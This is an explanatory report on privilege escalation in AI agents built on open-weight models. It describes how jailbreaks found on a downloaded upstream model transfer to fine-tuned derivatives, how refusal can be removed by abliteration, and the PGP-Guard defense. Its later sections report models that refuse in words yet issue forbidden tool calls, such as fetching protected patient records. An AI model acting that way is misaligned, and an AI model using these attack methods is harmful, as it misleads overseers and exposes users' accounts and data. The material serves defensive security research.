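# Privilege escalation through chained tool use in agents built on open-weight models with known jailbreaks

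## Open-weight models, agents, jailbreaks and privilege

Privilege escalation means gaining access, or getting an action performed, beyond what a person or task is authorized for. Security engineers have dealt with it for decades in operating systems and web applications. It takes a newer form in AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software performs it. An agent may have permission to read a company's files, send mail in an employee's name or reset passwords. Someone who can steer the model can use those permissions without having them, sometimes through a series of actions that each look normal.

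Developers can build such an agent on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company may choose one so that it can keep its data on its own machines or train the model on its own work. But an attacker can download the same model and search indefinitely for inputs that defeat its refusals, with no provider monitoring the attempts. How much damage the attacker can do then depends on whether those inputs still work on the company's agent and what the agent has permission to do.

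### From text to action

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the usual cycle. The harness assembles a context and passes it to the model. The context contains the system prompt (the developer's instructions and list of tools), the user's request, and every tool call so far with its result. The model then produces either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

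Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, express the same idea as a function. An agent takes its context and new events, such as a user's query or a tool's result, and returns a pair (T_a, r_a), where T_a is the set of actions for the system to carry out and r_a is a reply in natural language. The formalism doesn't require T_a and r_a to be consistent, so a pair could contain a polite refusal in r_a and a tool call in T_a.

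Suppose a company's engineers build a help desk agent. They download an open-weight model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it (train it further) on old support tickets, and connect it to four tools. These let it read tickets, search the internal wiki, reset an employee's password, and change which groups an employee belongs to. An employee's groups determine what she can open. Members of the payroll group can open payroll files, and members of the administrators group can open nearly everything. When an employee writes that she has locked herself out, the model calls the ticket tool, searches the wiki for the reset procedure, calls the reset tool with her username, and writes her a reply.

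All four tools work through one service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. When the reset call reaches the company's directory (the database of users and their rights), the directory checks whether the service account is allowed to reset passwords. The account has that right, so the reset goes through. The directory has no record of who wrote the ticket or which sentence in the context led the model to make the call.

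Kim and colleagues describe this as the default for current agents. The agent runs as a single principal, the security term for an identity that can hold rights, and it can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker's text is steering it. They contrast this with operating systems and browsers, which split programs into compartments and give each one only what its purpose requires. That practice follows the rule of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions that its current task needs. The help-desk agent breaks this rule most of the time. It needs only a wiki search to answer a question about the printer, yet it holds the power to make someone an administrator while it answers.

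### What "base model" means

Engineers use "base model" in two ways. One refers to a pretrained-only checkpoint, a model that has learned to continue text but has had no instruction or refusal training. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's initial training from the "post-training" that refines it afterwards. Refusal training belongs to the later stage, so a pretrained-only checkpoint has no trained refusals to bypass, and it makes little sense to talk about its known jailbreaks.

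In the other use, a base model is whatever model the engineers started from. For an agent, that is usually a published model that already follows instructions and declines some requests. "Upstream model" is a clearer name for it, and "derived model" is a clearer name for anything made by training or altering it further. At the help desk, the file the engineers downloaded is the upstream model, and the version they trained on tickets is a derived model.

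### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent treat data as instructions, and so follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

People constantly confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that he kept seeing the term used to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Jailbreaking subverts safety filters inside the model. Prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting the way it combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text from someone else. Willison argues that an attack isn't prompt injection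 unless trusted and untrusted text are combined.

Official terminology has not always matched Willison's. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and Willison objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that it wrongly classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. The NIST (2025) edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack that a system's primary user attempts through queries. The two overlap, since one message can both override a developer's instructions and defeat a refusal, but each can also happen alone.

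*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives an example of injection without a jailbreak. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attack does not bypass a refusal, because the system is meant to approve suitable CVs; the problem is that the instruction came from the candidate.

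A jailbreak can happen without an injection. For example, someone might run a downloaded model on his own laptop with no system prompt, tools or outside documents. He asks for a phishing email, the model declines, and he rewords the request until it complies. The context contains nobody else's instructions to override. Without tools, the model can only put text on his screen.

Injection is hard to eliminate because of how the model processes its input. David C compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards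 and Innovation (CAISI), also traces the weakness to the way agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task's data in one input.

Developers mark the parts of that input with role tags, but the tags seem to be a weak barrier. Willison (2026) reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that found models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from a user's untrusted input. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. That judgment is based on how current models work, and a different architecture could overturn it.

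He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Ji and colleagues give the example of an Android app that has no permission to read the phone's location but gets the location through the system settings app. The help-desk agent is like the settings app because it has real authority and takes requests from people who have less.

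### What counts as escalation

Security testers defined privilege escalation long before agents existed. According to OWASP's web application testing guide *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, it occurs when a user gets more resources or functionality than they are normally allowed, and the application should have prevented it. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* describes it from the attacker's side, as trying to gain higher-level permissions through system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

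OWASP distinguishes vertical escalation, which gives a user access to what belongs to more privileged accounts, such as an administrator's functions, from horizontal escalation, which gives access to what belongs to a similar account, such as another customer's bank details. At the help desk, an employee who gets the agent to add him to the administrators group has escalated vertically. If he gets it to reset a colleague's password and tell him the new one, he has escalated horizontally, or vertically if the colleague is an administrator. Salesforce's guidance for developers describes the administrator case in web applications, where a user who is not an administrator triggers a reset of the administrator's password and gets into the account with the new one.

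With an agent, though, whether an event counts as an escalation depends on whose rights serve as the baseline. All of these events exceed the employee's rights, but none exceeds the service account's, because that account may reset any password and change any group. The traditional definition only works here if the employee's identity stays attached to the request until the permission check, and the help desk loses that identity by using a single service account.

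Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation relative to the task instead of the account. Let q be a user's query, and let T_q be the minimal set of actions required to fulfill it. The agent moves through states S_0, S_1, ..., S_n and produces actions in each. It performs a privilege escalation in state S_i if it produces an action τ in that state that is not in T_q. An action includes its arguments, so resetting the wrong person's password falls outside T_q even when the task calls for a reset. Messages between agents also count as actions.

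The two definitions differ on whether an unnecessary but permitted file read counts as privilege escalation. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of her ticket, and the agent reads the ticket but also opens a file on parking rules. Both she and the service account have permission to read that file, so this is not privilege escalation in the operating-system sense. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it counts as privilege escalation because the summary did not require the file.

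Such a broad definition has some merit, because an agent that opens irrelevant files may be following planted instructions, and opening those files could be the first visible sign. But it also gives ordinary mistakes the same label as attacks. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them to. That is reasonable for a study of attacks, but a company monitoring a live agent can't assume it.

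A bigger difficulty is finding out what T_q contains. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that an imagined source of correct answers specifies it, and they concede that it is often unknown in advance. Suppose an employee writes that she can't open the payroll folder. She may need a new password, membership of the payroll group, or an explanation that she isn't allowed access. The agent has to investigate before anyone can say which. A task may also have two equally short solutions, in which case the minimal set isn't unique. So a defense can't simply compare each call with T_q as it comes in. SEAgent, the access-control system that Ji and colleagues built, relies on written policies instead.

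The definition also has trouble with dishonest users. If the query is "add me to the administrators group", the minimal set of actions that fulfills it is that group change. Read literally, the definition doesn't count this blatant abuse of the help desk as escalation. Ji and colleagues clearly mean to cover malicious users, whom they list among their attackers. But in their smart-home test of such an attack, they join a guest's malicious text to a harmless instruction from the homeowner, so the homeowner's task can be used to judge which actions were necessary. When a dishonest employee is the only person typing to the help desk, there is no second task to use, and someone still has to determine what he is entitled to.

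For agents, then, it is better to count an action as escalation when it exceeds the authorization of either the requester or the task. This definition covers the employee who asks to become an administrator and the reset of a stranger's password during a question about printers. The parking file case is worth logging, but it isn't an escalation.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. A system that checks permissions one call at a time will miss this kind of escalation. For example, the help-desk agent is allowed to reset passwords and reply to tickets, but it could reset a password and then reveal the new one to the wrong person in a reply.

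### What a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak changes what the model will do with the permissions the agent already has, but it grants no new ones. The service account has the same rights after a successful jailbreak, and the directory runs the same check on every call.

If the company removes the group-change tool and the service account's right to change groups, even a perfect jailbreak can't make the agent change a group. At most, the agent will falsely report that it did. If the company restores both and the harness has no further check, only the model's tendency to refuse can prevent an employee's request from changing the administrators group. That tendency is a statistical result of training and plays no part in the directory's permission checks. David C estimates the worst case of an injection as whatever could happen if the attacker had the tools directly. The same estimate applies to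 a jailbroken agent.

This also means an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful, but a password reset looks like routine work to a help-desk agent. Falsely claiming to own the account might be enough to get one.

### Three adversaries

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control, and its categories fit the three people most likely to misuse the help-desk agent.

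The ordinary user is an employee who can send messages to the agent, an ability NIST calls query access. He wants something his own account doesn't allow. He may try a jailbreak if the model refuses, or he may just lie about who he is or what his manager approved.

The outsider has no account and never talks to the agent. He has what NIST calls resource control, meaning he can alter something the agent will read, perhaps by sending an email that the help desk turns into a ticket. His method is indirect prompt injection. Kim and colleagues have this attacker in mind, and they treat the user as the victim, who asked for an ordinary service and can't be expected to judge the safety of each tool call.

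The operator controls the model itself, which NIST calls model control. Open weights are one way to get it. He doesn't need to trick the model out of its refusals, since he can train them away or remove them by abliteration, which means editing the model's weights or activations. What this gains him depends on his relationship to the company. A stranger who strips the safeguards from his own copy gets a compliant model but no access to the company's directory. A technician who runs the company's model server is more dangerous if the service account can do things that his own account can't. Ji and colleagues' results don't apply directly to the operator, because the adversary they consider knows the system's architecture and tools but cannot modify the weights.

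An attacker's knowledge is separate from their control. NIST ranks knowledge from black-box, where the attacker knows little about the model, to white-box, where they know everything about it, including the weights. An ordinary user of a closed model is usually near the black-box end. A user of an agent built on an open-weight model may also have only query access to the agent, but if they can find out which upstream model the company used, they can download and examine it. This copy lacks the company's fine-tuning, so its usefulness to the attacker depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

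## How jailbreaks carry over from a published model to models derived from it

Research since 2024 suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place most of whatever produces refusals in the upstream model. A jailbreak found on the attacker's copy may therefore also work against the help-desk agent, though it would be of little use if the company's fine-tuning had replaced what produces refusals.

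### Refusal as a signal inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn before the model predicts the next token. Each list is also a point in space, so researchers can look for a direction in which the activations shift when the input has some property, such as asking for something harmful.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Let H be the set of harmful instructions, B the set of harmless ones, and x(t) the activation for instruction t at a chosen layer and token position. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two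 averages:

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{t∈H} x(t) − (1/|B|) Σ_{t∈B} x(t)

Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behavior least.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Removing the direction would set the first number to zero for every input, and adding it would raise the first number by 4.

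Arditi and colleagues tested removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A permanent edit to the weights, which is the basis of abliteration, has the same effect as removing the direction each time the model runs.

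A single direction doesn't explain every refusal. Arditi and colleagues found differences between model families. After they edited Llama-2 7B, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a second set of test requests with no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The default system prompt did not protect the edited Qwen models in this way. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the system prompts alone did not account for the difference.

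In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of crime requests, requests with missing information, and requests beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma-2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. When they removed the safety direction from three models, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in four categories unrelated to safety. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds suppressed refusal broadly. An attacker may therefore need only one well-chosen direction, even though refusal has several components.

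None of the eleven kinds covers a request from someone who lacks the authority to make it. The help-desk agent might refuse to make an employee an administrator for that reason, and these experiments don't show whether that refusal depends on the same signal as a refusal to help with a crime.

The result also depends on what researchers count as refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts the models refused with those they did not, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) selects the direction whose removal most reduces the probability of opening words such as "Sorry". How a written reply begins is a poor guide to whether an agent will make a tool call.

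A jailbreak prompt can weaken the refusal signal without access to the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text appended to a request, keep the refusal direction from spreading through the model's activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make jailbreaks from quite different classes less effective. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. Different jailbreaks may therefore exploit a common mechanism. If a derived model keeps that mechanism, a prompt that jailbreaks the published model has a good chance of working on the derived one too.

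### Offline search and unpatchable copies

An attacker who has downloaded a model can search for jailbreaks unobserved. He can also read the model's activations after each attempt and learn more from them than from a refusal message. The first hostile message in the help desk's logs may be one he has already seen work on his own machine.

The search doesn't take much computing for small models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports about three minutes per prompt on Llama-2 7B, not counting the initial setup. The paper calls the vulnerability "long-lived", since many companies can build their models from one published model, including some models that nobody has deployed yet.

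Correcting the published model doesn't correct the models derived from it. Suppose the publisher trains the model to resist a jailbreak and releases a new version. The publisher can't switch every user to that version at once, as a provider that hosts its own model could, because the help desk runs its own file on its own machines. The company's engineers have to notice the release, download it, repeat the fine-tuning on support tickets, and test the agent again. Until they finish, the agent still has the old weakness, and the attacker can still practice on the old published model. Every other company that built on the same model has to do this work separately, and some will never do it.

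### Testing transfer to fine-tuned models

Tan and colleagues tested how often jailbreaks survive fine-tuning. Their attacker has the upstream model's weights and knows that the target derives from it, but doesn't know what data the company used for fine-tuning and can't test any messages on the target. An employee at the help desk can attack the agent more easily because he can talk to it.

The researchers used eight upstream chat models, seven with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The paper calls them "pretrained", but all eight had already received instruction and refusal training. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each of five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems), producing 40 derived models. The main attack test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.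 Without a jailbreak, both the upstream and the derived models complied with almost none of the AdvBench requests, so the fine-tuning, which sometimes weakens refusals, had not noticeably done so here.

Their measure is the transfer success rate (TSR). For a prompt x, let J_up(x) be 1 if a judge model rates the upstream model's answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, and let J_der(x) be the same for the derived model. For N prompts,

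TSR = (1/N) Σ J_up(x_i) · J_der(x_i)

The TSR is the number of prompts that jailbreak both models divided by the total number of prompts, including those that failed on the upstream model. If 60 of 100 prompts work on the upstream model and 45 of those also work on the derived model, the TSR is 45%, even though three quarters of the prompts that worked upstream carried over.

Tan and colleagues began with GCG, an automated attack from 2023. They generated prompts on each upstream model and tried them on all the derived models. Prompts from a model's own ancestor transferred consistently better than prompts from unrelated models, which is good evidence that the derived models had inherited weaknesses. The researchers then built a stronger attack, PGP, and the table compares its results with GCG's. The TSR columns show averages over five derived models.

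| Upstream model | GCG: success on upstream model | GCG: TSR | PGP: success on upstream model | PGP: TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% |
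| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% |

GCG's TSR was 9.4 to 39.6%, and PGP's was 62.6 to 89.0%. Part of that gap exists because GCG often failed even on the upstream model. If both columns describe the same prompts, dividing each TSR by the success rate beside it gives a rough estimate of the share of successful prompts that still worked after fine-tuning. The estimate is 36 to 56% for GCG, which is older and wasn't designed for this kind of transfer, and 67 to 89% for PGP.

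Results for other attacks varied widely. AutoDAN, another existing method that Tan and colleagues adapted to the same conditions, had a TSR of 78.6% on derivatives of DeepSeek and 2.8% on derivatives of Llama-2 13B. No single figure represents the rate at which jailbreaks transfer.

PGP worked better with the right ancestor but often didn't need it. Many pairings of an upstream model with another model's derivative still gave a TSR above 60%. Prompts from Qwen 7B even worked better on the DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen's own. Llama-2 13B was a much worse source, averaging about 37% on unrelated models' derivatives. A company therefore gets limited protection from concealing which model it started from, and it may not be able to. Tan and colleagues cite research that identified upstream models with over 90% accuracy from queries alone.

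An attacker who can also query the target does better still, with PGP's TSR on the five derivatives of Llama-2 7B rising from 66–78% to 75–85%. An employee with access to the help desk is closer to this position, though he would risk leaving a trail of suspicious messages.

### Other ways of adapting the model

Companies often adapt models with methods that are cheaper than retraining every parameter. One common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which in this experiment amounted to about 0.06% of the parameters of Llama-2 7B. PGP's TSR across the eight upstream models was 66 to 85% with LoRA, against 62 to 83% with full fine-tuning on the same dataset. This is unsurprising, since the attacker knows the original weights and LoRA doesn't change them.

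Companies commonly use preference training, which rewards answers that people prefer, to improve safety. Tan and colleagues applied it after fine-tuning, using a general reward model. PGP's TSR fell on every model, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but remained between 54 and 76%. Preference training aimed specifically at these jailbreaks might do better.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, made little difference. The TSR was 62 to 86% with 8-bit numbers and 57 to 82% with a 4-bit format called NF4. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data also had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on Llama-2 7B and one dataset.

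### Why the same prompts work

Tan and colleagues looked for the cause in the upstream model's activations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to predict whether a prompt that jailbreaks the upstream model will also jailbreak a derived one. They used some of the derived models to label the training examples and tested the probes on one they had left out. For Llama-2 7B, accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer onward. It stayed at that level when the left-out model had been trained on mathematics and the others had not.

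The upstream model's activations contain information about which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues think this is because harmless fine-tuning preserves the arrangement of activations that refusals depend on. The probe results are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, since a feature can predict transfer without causing it.

In June 2025, Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. The study later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They didn't set out to compare upstream models with their fine-tunes, so their evidence bears on the proposed cause more than on the size of the risk at the help desk.

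They first measured how similarly the models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations were nearest to it in a given model. If G is the set of all such neighbor pairs in one model and G′ the set in another, the models' similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This is the share of neighbor pairs found in either model that appear in both. It depends only on which prompts are neighbors, so two models can score high even if their activations have different lengths or point in different directions.

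They then applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. A judge scored the responses for both harmfulness and usefulness. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score, and its success as the highest of the ten scores. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they tested how well strength on one predicted success on the other.

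Among pairs of very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Dissimilar models sometimes shared jailbreaks too, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could arise simply because similar models have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions but none of its answers to harmful ones. To preserve the student's refusals, they added its own earlier refusals of harmful requests to the training data. Training Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks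 that worked well on the student became more successful against the teacher.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but imitation changes a student's style and knowledge as well as the measured similarity. Transfer also didn't rise and level off in step with similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

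The experiment also implies that an attacker might be able to improve his copy by asking the help desk agent ordinary questions about printers, which would not look suspicious, and training on the answers. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that check its output, because they can upgrade those separately. That is a considerable advantage for a company that cannot patch its model.

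*Understanding Adversarial Transfer (2025)* complicates the idea that shared representations explain why attacks transfer between models. It describes attacks that act directly on a language model's internal representations instead of its input. These attacks jailbroke the models they were built for but failed on others. The paper also proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can compute the same function through different representations.

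The results are compatible because a vector of internal changes is meaningful only in the model it was found in, while every model computes its own activations from the same text. Internal attacks did transfer between models that process both images and text when the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. But an outsider can send the help desk only text, so the company can take little reassurance from internal attacks failing to transfer.

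### A defense based on a secret transformation

Tan and colleagues tested several existing defenses against PGP. A filter that rejects unnatural-sounding text had no effect because PGP's prompts read naturally enough to pass. Reminding models to behave safely had modest effects on most of them. Circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts harmful internal states, worked better but left the TSR between 48.0% and 66.8%.

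Their own defense, PGP-Guard, reduced it to between 16.4 and 33.8%. Before fine-tuning, the company uses a secret random key to rearrange and rescale parts of the upstream model. Each change has a matching change elsewhere that cancels it, so the transformed model gives the same output as the public model for every input. The company then fine-tunes the transformed model as usual. Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.3% with the defense and 28.3% without, and the share of valid Python code on one programming dataset fell from 83.1 to 80.0%.

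TSR drops sharply, but Tan and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They argue that the secret transformation gives the company's model different internal representations from the ones the attacker studied. However, the attacker sends text, and before fine-tuning the transformed model f′ responds to any text exactly as the public model f does. Every jailbreak that works on f must therefore also work on f′ until fine-tuning begins, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning.

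Rearranging the model's internal units shouldn't provide the protection, because ordinary training would produce the same model with its units in a different order. Rescaling could, since it alters how much each training step changes the model's behavior. The researchers didn't test the two changes separately, so it is hard to know whether the defense would still work with different training settings.

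The defense also depends on secrecy. Tan and colleagues tested an attacker who guesses keys at random, with ten attempts for each of three upstream models, and the best results averaged a TSR of 29.9%. They acknowledge that an attacker who has the protected weights could in principle approximate the key, but they didn't test this. The defense therefore offers much less assurance if the company publishes its fine-tuned model, or if the attacker is the technician who runs its server. Even when the key stays secret, a TSR of 16 to 34% is high for an agent that can reset passwords.

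### From harmful text to unauthorized actions

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from models that are small and old by the standards of current agents. The eight main upstream models date from 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues also tested two 70-billion-parameter models, adapted only with LoRA, and PGP's TSR was 52 to 64%. They take this as a sign that the weakness persists at larger scales. It does, but TSR also falls with size in the comparable LoRA results. On the same dataset, it was 72, 66 and 61% for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, and 79 and 56% for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3. Two families aren't enough to establish a trend, and the figures for 7B models may not apply to a much larger model with newer safety training.

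The main experiments also measured a different outcome, which was whether a judge model rated a written answer as harmful. Two people checked 50 of the successes and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague or incomplete, often because the model had switched to role-play. A vague answer may still count as a safety failure for a chatbot, but at the help desk it has no effect unless the model also produces a valid tool call with the right username or group. Judging only the written answer could also miss successful attacks, since an agent can refuse in words and make the call anyway.

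The requests in AdvBench are a poor match for help-desk work. They are for things like malware and instructions for identity theft, which refusal training specifically targets. TSR has no bearing on an attack in which a false claim of identity is enough to get a password reset. It is relevant when the agent recognizes a request as improper and would refuse it without a jailbreak, as it might if an employee openly asked to join the administrators group.

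The text around the attacker's prompt could change the result as well. An agent also reads the developer's instructions, a ticket and perhaps several wiki pages. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt alone restored many of the edited Llama-2 models' refusals, so a jailbreak that works on the upstream model by itself could fail inside an agent. But an employee attacking the agent can revise his prompt after seeing its replies, which the attacker in Tan and colleagues' main experiments cannot do.

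Given these results, a jailbreak on the upstream model is a reason to test the agent, and the company has little basis for relying on its fine-tuning to stop one. The results don't measure how often an attacker would get an unauthorized password reset. To find out, the company would have to submit the prompts as tickets in a test environment and count how many passwords were reset in the directory.

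## Why a model that refuses in words may still make the tool call

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a model refuses a request and carries it out in the same turn. A user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with a simulated patient-record tool, for a patient's full record without an access request. The model replied that it could not do this and that unauthorized access violated privacy rules. It also produced a call to the record tool with an invented patient number and the option for protected health information switched on. Anyone reading only the reply would have counted this as a refusal.

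### One model, two outputs

The model generates both the reply and the call one token at a time, and nothing requires the two to agree. If the help-desk agent writes that it can't make someone an administrator but also produces the group-change call, the harness still runs it.

Refusal training mostly teaches a model what to write, because people or other models rate its written answers. The model can learn from this to answer a harmful request with an apology. A tool call looks quite different from an apology, and the training may have included few cases where the right response was to make no call. Whether the model also learns to withhold calls depends on how it generalizes from written answers.

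In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) propose the dual pathway hypothesis, which holds that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, so safety training on one doesn't fully transfer to the other. They observed only the models' behavior, so they could detect a gap between words and calls but not determine its cause.

### Comparing chat with tool use

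Gupta and colleagues measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each harmful request has three versions: a chat message with no tools, a normal request with tools available, and a request with tools and added jailbreak-style pressure. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful prompts, which they ran on five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

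Each domain has five tools, such as one that changes a grade or one that starts a wire transfer. Each tool has one forbidden action, for a total of 20. Code checks the name and arguments of each tool call and flags the call if, for example, the approval field is empty. These checks flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of tool runs on benign requests. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, decided which chat replies were refusals.

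The main measure is conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat. For tool mode m, which is either normal or pressured,

D_m = |{t ∈ R : the matched tool run in mode m is unsafe}| / |R|

Suppose the help desk's engineers write ten improper requests. In chat, without tools, the model refuses eight and complies with two. The engineers then run the matched versions with the four tools connected. Two of the eight requests that the model refused in chat now produce a forbidden call, such as adding an employee to the administrators group, and so does one of the two it complied with. Conditioned divergence is 2/8, or 25%, while the overall unsafe rate is 3/10, or 30%. Conditioned divergence counts only the requests that the model refused in chat, so it measures how often the model makes a forbidden call despite having refused the matching request.

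The table gives the results. The paper doesn't report the unsafe rate for requests that a model had not refused in chat, but it can be estimated from the other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence, normal | Unsafe rate without a chat refusal, normal | Conditioned divergence, pressured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% | 34.7% |
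| Llama-3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% | 9.8% |

Under normal prompting, conditioned divergence ranged from 9.8 to 51.9%. Every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so a refusal is somewhat informative, but for Qwen the difference was only about ten percentage points. A model's overall refusal rate is also a poor guide to its divergence. Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's.

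The added pressure raised divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models. Most of the divergence was present without the pressure. An ordinary request from an employee might therefore lead the help-desk agent to make a forbidden tool call, even if the same model would refuse that request in chat.

### Whether the wording explains the gap

In this benchmark, the tool versions of the prompts tell the model to use particular tools, while the chat versions don't mention any. The models may therefore have been responding to the more direct instruction rather than to the presence of tools. Gupta and colleagues concede that they can't separate the two explanations.

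Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) offer the best answer to this objection in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and kept the text of each request the same while changing the instructions around it. They began with plain chat, then added instructions to behave as an agent. Next they made the relevant tools visible but told the model to answer in prose. Finally, they told it to carry out the request with the tools.

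Telling a model to behave as an agent changed refusal rates only slightly, by between −2 and +8 percentage points. Making the tools visible reduced refusal in all eight open-weight models, by 6 to 39 points, even when the only instruction about the reply was to write prose. Adding an instruction to act brought the total reduction to between 15.5 and 84.4 points. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% with tools visible and 10% when told to act.

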